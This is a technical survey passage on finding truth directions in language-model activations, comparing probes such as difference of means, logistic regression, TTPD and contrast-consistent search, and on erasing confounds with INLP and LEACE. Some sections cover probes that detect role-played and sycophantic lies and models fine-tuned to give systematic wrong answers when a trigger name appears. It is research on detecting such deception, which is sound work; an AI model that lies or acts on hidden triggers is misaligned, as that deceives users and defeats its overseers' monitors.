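EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, argues for using the difference of means to edit activations. An experimenter who wants to make an activation "more true" does not know which direction w the rest of the model uses to read truth. If w were known, the most efficient edit would be along w. The argument assumes only that the model's readout is linear and predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess. This allows for noisy labels, and for a model that relies on a concept merely related to truth, such as what most people believe.

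Any such readout must have w·δ > 0. Suppose instead that w·δ ≤ 0, so the true statements score no higher on average than the false ones. The logistic loss and most other classification losses are convex, so replacing every score in a class with the class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because the true statements' score rises or stays the same, and the false statements' score falls or stays the same. The result is a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the original readout's, which contradicts the assumption that the readout beat every constant guess.

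Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore raises the score of every readout that the assumption allows. Adding any other direction lowers the score of at least one allowed readout. In the example, the assumption allows a truth readout along (0.3, 0.95) because its dot product with (1, 0) is positive. Adding the separator (0.8, −0.6) changes that readout's score by 0.24 − 0.57 = −0.33, so statements score as less true.

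This guarantee fixes the sign of the change but does little to constrain its size. It also covers readouts that barely beat a constant guess, which training gives a model little reason to use. A model that had learned to cancel the nuisance would read along (0.8, −0.6). Adding the separator would raise its score by 1, while adding the difference of means, (1, 0), would raise it by 0.8. The difference of means is therefore a cautious choice when the readout is unknown, but it can be slightly inefficient when the model reads well. Steering experiments seem to favour it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best steering directions were consistently closer to the difference of means than the best probes were.

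The difference of means is also the direction to remove to delete a concept. According to EleutherAI, neutralising it is both necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly readable information about a two-valued concept. In the example, deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves only the second number, which is ±2.4 depending on the nuisance and is unrelated to truth. Deleting the component along the separator leaves a score of ±0.6 for truth plus ±3 for the nuisance, so true statements still score higher on average and a probe could still beat chance.

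### How the estimators compare on held-out contexts

Bürger and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They trained four methods on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements: logistic regression, the difference of means, their own TTPD, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. The difference of means gives a direction but no threshold, so they fitted a threshold afterwards on the projected activations.

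They tested the methods on topics left out of training and on role-played lies. For the lies, they gave the model 26 scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. They sampled four replies to each version and sorted the 208 replies by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over 20 training runs for the topics and 100 for the lies.

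| Method | Unseen topics | Role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Logistic regression was slightly ahead of the difference of means on unseen topics, but more than ten points behind on role-played lies, where its results also varied much more between runs. It found 57% of the clear lies, with a standard deviation of 26 points, while TTPD found 91%.

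I group TTPD with the difference of means here because, on balanced data, the two use the same direction and differ only in the threshold. Bao and colleagues found that, on questions about a passage, TTPD's output distribution and calibration curve resembled those of the plain difference of means. The results for lies therefore compare logistic regression with two versions of one direction, both of which did better.

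Logistic regression's errors on the lies came mainly from its direction and only partly from its threshold. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was about 0.86, compared with about 1.00 for t_G. Bürger and colleagues suggest that logistic regression generalises worse because it learns the direction and the threshold at the same time. Another possible explanation, based on the filter account, is that logistic regression learned to cancel features that vary among short factual sentences, and that those features behave differently in a sales conversation.

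Their data do not show which estimator finds the shared direction better. They fitted a logistic regression without a threshold to centred activations, and its direction separated true from false statements on unseen topics about as well as t_G did. Testing the same probe on the role-played lies would help, because if it still failed there, learning the threshold at the same time as the direction could not be the cause.

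Their results on number comparisons also suggest that the quality of logistic regression's direction depends heavily on the training sample. TTPD labelled "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" sentences with 98% and 99% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 point over 30 runs. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points.

Marks and Tegmark found that, in the LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means transferred worse than logistic regression and CCS at 7 billion parameters and about as well at 13 and 70 billion. They used C⁻¹δ only on held-out statements from the training dataset, where the covariance is the same, and plain δ on every other dataset. This matches the example, in which the C⁻¹ correction helps only while the nuisance keeps its direction.

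Bao and colleagues found that the type of probe mattered little for negations in the stronger models they tested. When they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple statements and tested them on questions, a linear support vector machine did best. Like logistic regression without a penalty, this method favors a wide margin between the classes, so its success is evidence against a simple rule that margin-based methods transfer badly. But with their setting (ν = 0.5), at least half of the training statements contribute to the direction, which brings it closer to an average. In their tests on passages and summaries, logistic regression and a small neural network varied more between runs than the support vector machine and the difference of means.

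They also tested whether an estimator can produce a truth direction from an untrained model. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUROC for statements about animals was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the difference of means. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0.

Ying and colleagues preferred logistic regression, contrary to Bürger and colleagues' results on lies. They compared it with the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, by average transfer among their five kinds of true and false statement, and chose it with a weak penalty of 10⁻⁴. Their procedure favoured logistic regression, because they had used it to shortlist the five layers at which they compared the methods. Four of the five kinds of statement also share one prompt, in which the user asks for a fact.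 Nuisance features probably stay much the same across such similar contexts, so a filter such as logistic regression should do well there.

The penalty can also affect the conclusions. In Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant pushes sycophantic lies away from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, the same effect appeared with a penalty of 1 but not with a penalty of 10⁻⁴.

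Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, give further evidence that simple probes can still work when the context changes. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths questions whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes still recovered the correct answer, even on harder problems. EleutherAI cites this work and Marks and Tegmark's as evidence that the difference of means reads concepts robustly when the data change, but has no theoretical explanation for it. The two-number example suggests a partial explanation, which is that a nuisance independent of the label does not affect δ, so δ stays the same when the nuisance changes direction.

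### Choosing an estimator

Logistic regression with a tuned penalty is the better choice for a monitor that will run on text much like its training data, because the features it learns to cancel will still be there. Its small lead on unseen topics is consistent with this. The case for it gets stronger as the training data cover more contexts, because a feature that changes direction between contexts then shows up as scatter that the probe can learn to avoid. It is also the better choice when something in the data is partly correlated with the label and the researcher cannot rebalance the data.

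The difference of means is better for small datasets, for text unlike the training data, and for steering. It needs only two averages, while linear discriminant analysis also needs the inverse of a covariance matrix. That inverse doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than numbers in each activation. Bürger and colleagues' set of statements about animals, for example, has 164 examples for activations of 4,096 numbers. In such cases, the researcher has to add a correction, and the result depends on that correction. However, the difference of means needs balanced data, and its threshold usually needs resetting in a new context.

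No estimator can separate the shared component from the context-specific one using data from a single context. The difference of means returns their sum, and linear discriminant analysis multiplies that sum by C⁻¹, which reweights the two parts without separating them.

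## What do contrast pairs and averaging across templates cancel?

A contrast pair is two texts that are alike except for the concept, such as one question answered "Yes" and then "No". Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the two texts have in common. Averaging over many templates shrinks whatever differs from one template to the next. Neither step removes a feature that appears along with the concept in every pair and every template.

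### What subtraction leaves

In the additive model, both texts of pair i have the same context mean μₖ. They also share a content term cᵢ, which covers the topic and wording and was part of the noise ε before. The texts still differ in a token or two, and those tokens contribute e⁺ to one activation and e⁻ to the other:

x⁺ = μₖ + cᵢ + (s + uₖ) + e⁺

x⁻ = μₖ + cᵢ − (s + uₖ) + e⁻

x⁺ − x⁻ = 2(s + uₖ) + (e⁺ − e⁻)

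The mean and the content cancel, but s and uₖ remain in the same proportion as before. The token difference also remains, along with a little noise in each line.

The average of the pair differences is exactly the difference of means over the same texts. Pairing helps because every topic appears once on each side, whereas unpaired classes differ in content by chance. If the variance from content is nine times the variance from the remaining noise, unpaired data needs ten times as many texts for the same precision.

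What cancels depends on how the researcher builds the pair. In the two-direction model, t_P responds to whether the city and the country belong together. A researcher can pair "Paris is in France" with a false sentence in at least two ways.

| False half of the pair | Difference in the truth directions | Token difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Japan" | 2(t_G + t_P) | "France" against "Japan" |
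| "Paris is not in France" | 2t_G | "not" |

"Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is not in France" (false) both name the country Paris is in, so subtracting one from the other cancels t_P and keeps the general direction t_G. The difference also includes the effect of the word "not", but that effect has the opposite sign in the pair "Paris is not in Japan" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false). Averaging over equal numbers of both types of pair leaves only t_G.

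### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs without labels showing which half is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it for yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They write out each question once with each answer and record the two activations.

Let aᵢ be +1 if the right answer to question i is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation is then

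2aᵢ(s + uₖ) + d

where d is the constant difference between a text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". The truth term changes sign from question to question and d does not. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" half. This removes d. They normalise each prompt template separately, so the template's mean goes too.

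A linear probe then turns the normalised activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term favors confident outputs. A probe that detected the association between cats and mammals would do poorly, because the association is equally strong in both texts and would push p⁺ and p⁻ the same way. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which label is which. Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever labelling scores better.

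Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the models' answers. Most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the normalisation and little from the loss, since taking the direction along which the pair differences vary most, without using the loss, gave 70.1%.

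### When the largest remaining difference is not truth

The success of that simple method also points to the weakness of the whole approach, which assumes that truth is the largest difference left once d is gone. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the normalisation removes the most salient feature of the pair differences, the syntactic one, but the next most salient feature may not be knowledge.

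Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss, and its averaged prediction is h. The theorem does not show that training finds such probes or that a linear probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on real activations.

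One experiment paired two copies of each film review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both. On Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

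This looks impossible at first, because both texts of a pair contain the same added word and subtraction should cancel it. The additive model leaves out interactions. Principal component analysis and k-means received only pair differences, so the effect of the label on the activation must have depended on which word followed. Write hᵢ = +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let b be the direction of this interaction. The normalised difference is

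2aᵢ(s + uₖ) + 2hᵢb

Truth is also an interaction, between the review and the label, so subtraction treats both interactions alike. A method that doesn't use labels finds whichever of (s + uₖ) and b is longer. When labels are available, multiplying each difference by aᵢ and averaging cancels b, because the added word is unrelated to the review. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, though they report its accuracy on the training data.

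A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When each prompt included a character called Alice who thought the review was positive or negative, the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the label repeated the word used for Alice's opinion. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL resisted one mention of her opinion but showed the same pattern after five mentions.

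They also tried a version without this verbal cue. The prompt's worked examples showed Alice refusing to classify any text as being about a company, and gave her dislike of capitalism as the reason. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts but classified other topics well. Principal component analysis and k-means were mostly accurate here, so the outcome depends on the method as well as the data.

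Normalising within groups can remove a known distraction. The interaction contributes +2b to every difference in the "Banana" pairs and −2b in the "Shed" pairs, so subtracting each group's mean removes that contribution. The groups must be defined by the distraction, not the answer. If a clustering algorithm grouped the pairs by whether the review was positive, the same subtraction would remove the truth signal.

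### Contrastive activation addition

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour usually know which half of each pair shows it, so they can average the differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions where one of two answers shows a behaviour such as sycophancy or refusal. They appended "A" to one copy of each question and "B" to the other, recorded the activation at the letter, and subtracted the activation for the opposite behaviour from the activation for the target behaviour. The steering vector is the mean of these differences.

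The two prompts differ in a single token, so the token difference is small but not zero. In the paper's plots, the activations always separate by letter, but they separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The letter cancels if the target behaviour is option "A" in half of the questions. If it is "A" in 70%, then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference between the letters stays in the vector, however many questions the researcher adds.

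Earlier work built a steering vector from one pair and found it sensitive to the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues argue that using hundreds of diverse pairs reduces noise. But every pair in their datasets is a multiple-choice question, so all the pairs contain whatever is specific to how the model represents the behaviour in that format. This part belongs to uₖ, and averaging does not cancel it. The vectors also had effects on open-ended questions, so they are not purely about the format.

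### Function vectors, an average without a subtraction

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged without subtracting anything. They gave models prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as words followed by their antonyms, and looked for attention heads that carry the task. Each layer has several attention heads, which write separate outputs to the residual stream.

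1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task.
2. Run the model on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Sum the averages of the heads with the largest effects (ten heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). This sum is the function vector.

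The shuffled prompts only help to choose the heads, and their activations are not subtracted. Anything that the selected heads write for every prompt in the same format therefore stays in the vector. Todd and colleagues tested whether the vectors depend on the template by adding them to 20 other templates, which varied the prefixes and the separators between examples. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 76.2% on shuffled prompts and 40.0% on prompts without examples, compared with 32.3% and 6.2% without the vectors. On the original template, the vectors reached 90.8% and 57.5%. Most of the effect remained on the new templates, but the loss of 15 to 18 points suggests that part of it depended on the original one.

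Larger changes of format change the vectors more. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and cause, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts in English. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, whichever relation they came from. Subtracting each format's mean vector would remove most of what those vectors share, but function vectors are built without this step. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports slightly different results. Its open-ended vectors still group by relation across two languages, and only the multiple-choice vectors merge into one cluster.

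The format component of the vectors affects what the model writes. Opiełka and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B towards the antonym of "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mostly raised the probabilities of the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the opening bracket by 53 points.

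They then scored each head by comparing its outputs across all pairs of prompts and measuring how closely the similarities matched whether the two prompts showed the same relation, regardless of format. Summing the best heads gave vectors that raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when they came from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads by this score and the top 20 by effect on the answer had at most four in common. Choosing the parts of a model that agree across formats is an alternative to averaging a direction over formats. Choosing heads by their effect on the answer picks out the same heads as before even when the patched activations come from several formats, so mixing formats is not enough by itself.

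### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose that template k gives the direction s + tₖ, where the shared part s has length 1 and the template part tₖ has length 2. If the template parts are independent, they are nearly perpendicular to one another and to s, as random directions in a large space are. The average over n templates still contains all of s, but the template parts partly cancel and their average has length 2/√n. The cosine similarity between the average and s is

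1/√(1 + 4/n)

Now let every template also contain the same unwanted component g, perpendicular to s and of length 1. Averaging leaves g intact, and the cosine becomes

1/√(2 + 4/n)

| Templates averaged | Cosine with s, template parts independent | Cosine with s, every template also containing g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.71 |

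In the right-hand column, going from 16 templates to 64 barely helps. Checking whether the templates agree does not reveal the problem, because an unwanted component that they all share makes them agree more. The cosine between two directions is 1/5 = 0.20 without g and 2/6 = 0.33 with it. Averaging can fix this only if g reverses in some of the templates. If half contain +g and half −g, the right-hand column becomes the same as the left.

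Adding more pairs is not a substitute for adding more templates. Suppose each pair also adds independent noise of length 10, and the researcher has 1,000 pairs. If all of them use one template, averaging cuts the noise to about 0.3 but leaves the template part at 2, for a cosine of 0.44. Spreading the pairs over 16 templates raises the cosine to 0.86.

The templates also have to be independent. Sixteen templates made by combining four openings with four closings are not. If the opening and the closing contribute equally to tₖ, the average over all sixteen has a cosine of 0.71 with s, the same as the average over four independent templates. If the wordings in Noël's experiment were independent, the cosine of 0.37 between their directions would mean that an average over 16 has a cosine of 0.95 with whatever they share. The real figure would be lower because his wordings reuse the same phrases.

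### How many pairs and templates are enough?

The evidence on pairs is fairly encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained CCS with a single prompt per dataset and a varying number of unlabelled pairs, then tested it on all the prompts for that dataset. It often did well with very few pairs, and sometimes with one, although results varied a lot between datasets. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimated 1,036 concept directions from stories, and estimated the noise in each by comparing independent estimates from separate halves of the stories. In all three models, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in its direction. That is a demanding test, since some neighbours are very close. In Qwen3-8B, for example, "warmth vs coldness" and "empathy vs indifference" had a cosine of 0.943. But the stories in both halves presumably came from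 the same procedure, so the test measures the noise from sampling stories and would not reveal a component that all the stories share.

Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference in accuracy between using one template and using several. Using a single template was slightly worse on questions about a passage for two of three models, and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla. The choice of template did matter, however, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, especially principal component analysis and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

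Experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest why both can be true. They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements either alone or in one of four templates that put an instruction before the statement and "Answer:" after it. One instruction was to say whether the statement was correct, and another was to say whether it was true or false. On simple facts, negated facts and conjunctions of two facts, probes trained on bare statements were almost orthogonal to those trained on instructed prompts. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had high cosine similarity with one another. Varying the wording of a question therefore covers only a narrow range of contexts, and using several such templates may add little to using one.

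The control experiments narrow down what turns the direction. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing "Answer:" while keeping the question "Is the following correct?" gave probes closely aligned with those from bare statements, so the question alone does not turn the direction. It seems to matter that the probe reads the activation after a cue to answer, where the model is preparing its reply, and not at the end of the statement. Putting a meaningless phrase or "Read the following sentence." before the statement, with "Answer:" kept at the end, also moved the direction away from the bare one, but by less than the instructions to judge truth did.

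Nearly orthogonal probes sometimes still worked on each other's data. When probes trained on bare statements were tested on instructed prompts, their accuracy dropped sharply at some layers for simple and negated facts, and at all layers for statements that require counting. Probes for arithmetic held up better. Part of the angle between probes may come from logistic regression, because its weights can change direction with a template's nuisance features even if the truth component stays the same.

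For averaging, the mix of templates matters more than their number. If bare statements give one direction and instructed prompts give a perpendicular direction of equal length, an average over ten instructed templates and one bare template has a cosine of only 0.10 with the bare direction. Weighting the two families equally raises this to 0.71, and the average then has the same cosine with the instructed direction. This average is a compromise between the two directions, which share no component because they are perpendicular.

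## How are topic and dataset confounds projected out?

Averaging over templates cannot remove a component that every template contains. If researchers can label that component, for example as a topic, a dataset or a polarity, they can remove it from the activations directly. The methods range from subtracting a mean to LEACE, a formula that erases all linearly readable information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. Each method can damage the truth signal when the confound and truth are correlated in the data.

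### Subtracting each dataset's mean

The simplest method is to subtract each dataset's mean activation from every activation in that dataset. In the additive model, this removes μₖ, the shift that comes with a topic or sentence form. It does not remove uₖ, the context-specific part of the truth direction, because uₖ has opposite signs for true and false statements and averages to zero.

That holds only if each dataset has as many true statements as false ones. If a fraction q of a dataset's statements are true, its mean is μₖ + (2q − 1)(s + uₖ), so centring also subtracts some of the truth signal. At q = 0.9, true statements end up at 0.2(s + uₖ) and false ones at −1.8(s + uₖ). When this dataset is pooled with an equally large one that is 10% true, true statements average 0.36 along a shared truth direction, compared with 1 for balanced datasets. In a dataset that contains only true statements,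 centring removes the truth signal entirely.

Centring also requires knowing which dataset each text belongs to, which a monitor's operator rarely knows for a live conversation. A projection avoids this problem because it applies the same operation to every activation.

### Removing one direction

To remove a direction w from an activation x, compute

x′ = x − w(w·x)/|w|²

The fraction (w·x)/|w|² measures how much of w the activation x contains, and the formula subtracts that multiple of w. The result x′ satisfies w·x′ = 0, so a probe along w gives every text the same score.

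In the two-number example from the section on estimators, a true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it. Suppose the nuisance is formality, and formal text adds (1.8, 2.4) while informal text subtracts it. All four combinations of truth and formality are equally common. The formal statements have mean (1.8, 2.4) and the informal ones (−1.8, −2.4), so their difference points along the unit vector w = (0.6, 0.8).

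For a true, formal statement, x = (2.8, 2.4) and w·x = 1.68 + 1.92 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) leaves (0.64, −0.48). The table also shows the result of removing (1, 3), the maximum-margin separator between formal and informal statements. Logistic regression without a penalty would therefore find this direction.

| Statement | Activation | After removing (0.6, 0.8), the difference of means | After removing (1, 3), the probe's weights |
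|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2.8, 2.4) | (0.64, −0.48) | (1.8, −0.6) |
| True, informal | (−0.8, −2.4) | (0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0) |
| False, formal | (0.8, 2.4) | (−0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0) |
| False, informal | (−2.8, −2.4) | (−0.64, 0.48) | (−1.8, 0.6) |

Projecting out the difference of means erases formality completely, and true statements still differ from false ones. But the truth component shrinks from length 1 to 0.8 and turns by about 37°, because the truth direction overlapped with the formality direction and the projection removed the overlap.

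Projecting out the probe's weights works much worse. Formal statements now average (0.9, −0.3) and informal ones (−0.9, 0.3), so formality is still readable. Two of the four types, one true and one false, also land on the same point. The weights (1, 3) are a filter for reading formality from the activations, whereas the difference of means is the pattern that formality adds to them, so removing formality requires projecting out the difference of means.

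### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the step to remove the leftover information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier for the unwanted property, project the data onto the classifier's nullspace (the set of vectors it scores as zero), and train a new classifier on the result. They stop when no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection.

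Ravfogel et al. tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe word vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, so some gender information remained in a non-linear form.

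Because INLP removes filters instead of patterns, it may need many rounds to erase one simple property. In the example, the second round removes the only direction left and all four activations become (0, 0), so the truth signal disappears along with formality. Activations with thousands of numbers have many more directions left after two rounds, but the damage can still be large. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, ran 20 rounds of INLP to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an earlier language model with 768 numbers per activation. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

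Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection removing the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that INLP removes subtler forms of bias.

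### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes a concept in one step and with the smallest possible change to the activations. It is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. A projection must therefore delete every direction in which the class means differ. With 18 part-of-speech tags there are at most 17 such directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT, while INLP removed 360.

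The theorem fixes the directions that the projection deletes but leaves open where the remaining points land. An orthogonal projection, like the one in the previous table, moves each point to the nearest place where the deleted component is zero. LEACE instead minimises the average squared change over the whole dataset, using the correlations between the numbers in the activation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

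Here μ is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening. The formula finds the part of each activation that is linearly related to the label, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it from the activation.

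For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · w·(x − μ)/(w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w is the filter that linear discriminant analysis would use, and δ is the matching pattern. LEACE reads the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

In the example, w depends only on the second number of the activation, because that number reflects only formality. LEACE can therefore work out each statement's formality exactly and subtract (1.8, 2.4) from formal statements and −(1.8, 2.4) from informal ones. True statements end up at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), which recovers the truth component exactly because the example has no noise. The mean squared change is 9, compared with 9.36 for the orthogonal projection.

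The choice of erasure method matters in large models too. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, fitting the erasers layer by layer because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE and the orthogonal method both guarantee that the tags cannot be recovered linearly, so the orthogonal method's extra loss probably comes from damage to other features. Using that method alone would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

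The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a neural network may still recover the concept. It also holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on that same data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, which doesn't show whether the concept is erased on new data. The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted this limit for INLP, where gender can be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses.

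### When the confound goes with truth

The erasure in the example works cleanly because formality and truth are independent in the data. If they are correlated, the difference between formal and informal statements also contains some truth. Let ρ be the correlation between the two labels. The difference of means then points along (1.8 + ρ, 2.4), and LEACE moves each statement to

(y − ρz, 0)

where y is +1 for true and −1 for false, and z is +1 for formal and −1 for informal.

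| Share of statements where truth and formality match | ρ | True, formal | True, informal | Average of true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 9/10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| All | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

The average truth signal is now 1 − ρ², which shrinks as the correlation grows. Formality can also be read again within the true statements, but with its sign reversed, so formal statements score lower than informal ones. Across the whole dataset, this reversal exactly offsets the tendency of formal statements to be true, so the two formality groups have equal means. A probe that uses the first number would still depend on formality when applied to new data.

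Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that probe-based erasers such as INLP can also mix the concept to be removed with features needed for the main task. They consider activations in which some numbers hold only the concept and the others hold only the task features. They prove that a maximum-margin probe for the concept can still use the task features, even if the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy. This happens whenever the task features also separate the concept labels among the statements closest to the boundary, because the probe can then widen its margin by using them. The mixing occurs in the first projection, and later rounds cannot undo it.

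Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on natural language inference, sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept was correlated with the task, the more task information INLP removed, until the task classifier was guessing at random. They also started from classifiers that did not use the concept at all. INLP either lowered their accuracy or made them depend on the concept, whatever the correlation. A fall in accuracy after removing a suspected confound therefore does not prove that the probe was relying on it.

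LEACE avoids the margin problem by using class means, but the table shows that it cannot avoid the correlation. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on these activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

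Two modifications try to protect the task signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, which erases one label while keeping the covariance between the activations and another. It tended to preserve accuracy better than other erasers when the two labels were highly correlated. But it would keep too much for finding a truth direction. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the difference of means for truth points along (1.9, 1.2), which includes some formality, and SPLICE would preserve that difference unchanged.

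The other modification removes the confound separately within each class. Among true statements alone, formal and informal ones differ by (3.6, 4.8) no matter how strongly formality correlates with truth, because all of them are true. Ravfogel and colleagues used this idea in a variant of INLP that trains each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. He and colleagues built the same idea into LEACE and tested it on image embeddings. On chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis, their version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE.

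He and colleagues also prove that if the confound and the task are associated, no eraser can make the confound unreadable both overall and within each class without removing the task's whole linear signal. Someone who wants to hide the confound may want both guarantees, but a researcher looking for a truth direction needs only the within-class one, because they can accept that formality is predictable from truth.

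Removing a confound within classes still requires examples of each combination of class and confound. Affirmative statements alone don't include every combination of truth and association (see the section on estimators), so erasing association from them also erases truth. Balancing the data is therefore at least as important as choosing the eraser.

The layer also matters, because an eraser cannot separate features that the model has not yet separated. Factual truth and polarity become separate in the middle layers, but Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth in arithmetic keeps developing into the late layers. Projecting out polarity at a layer that works for factual statements may therefore not work for arithmetic.

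### What is left after the truth directions are removed

Researchers can also project out truth directions to see whether anything else in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues projected out both of theirs, t_G and t_P. True and false statements about cities could still be separated, but the direction that separated them failed on other topics (see the first section).

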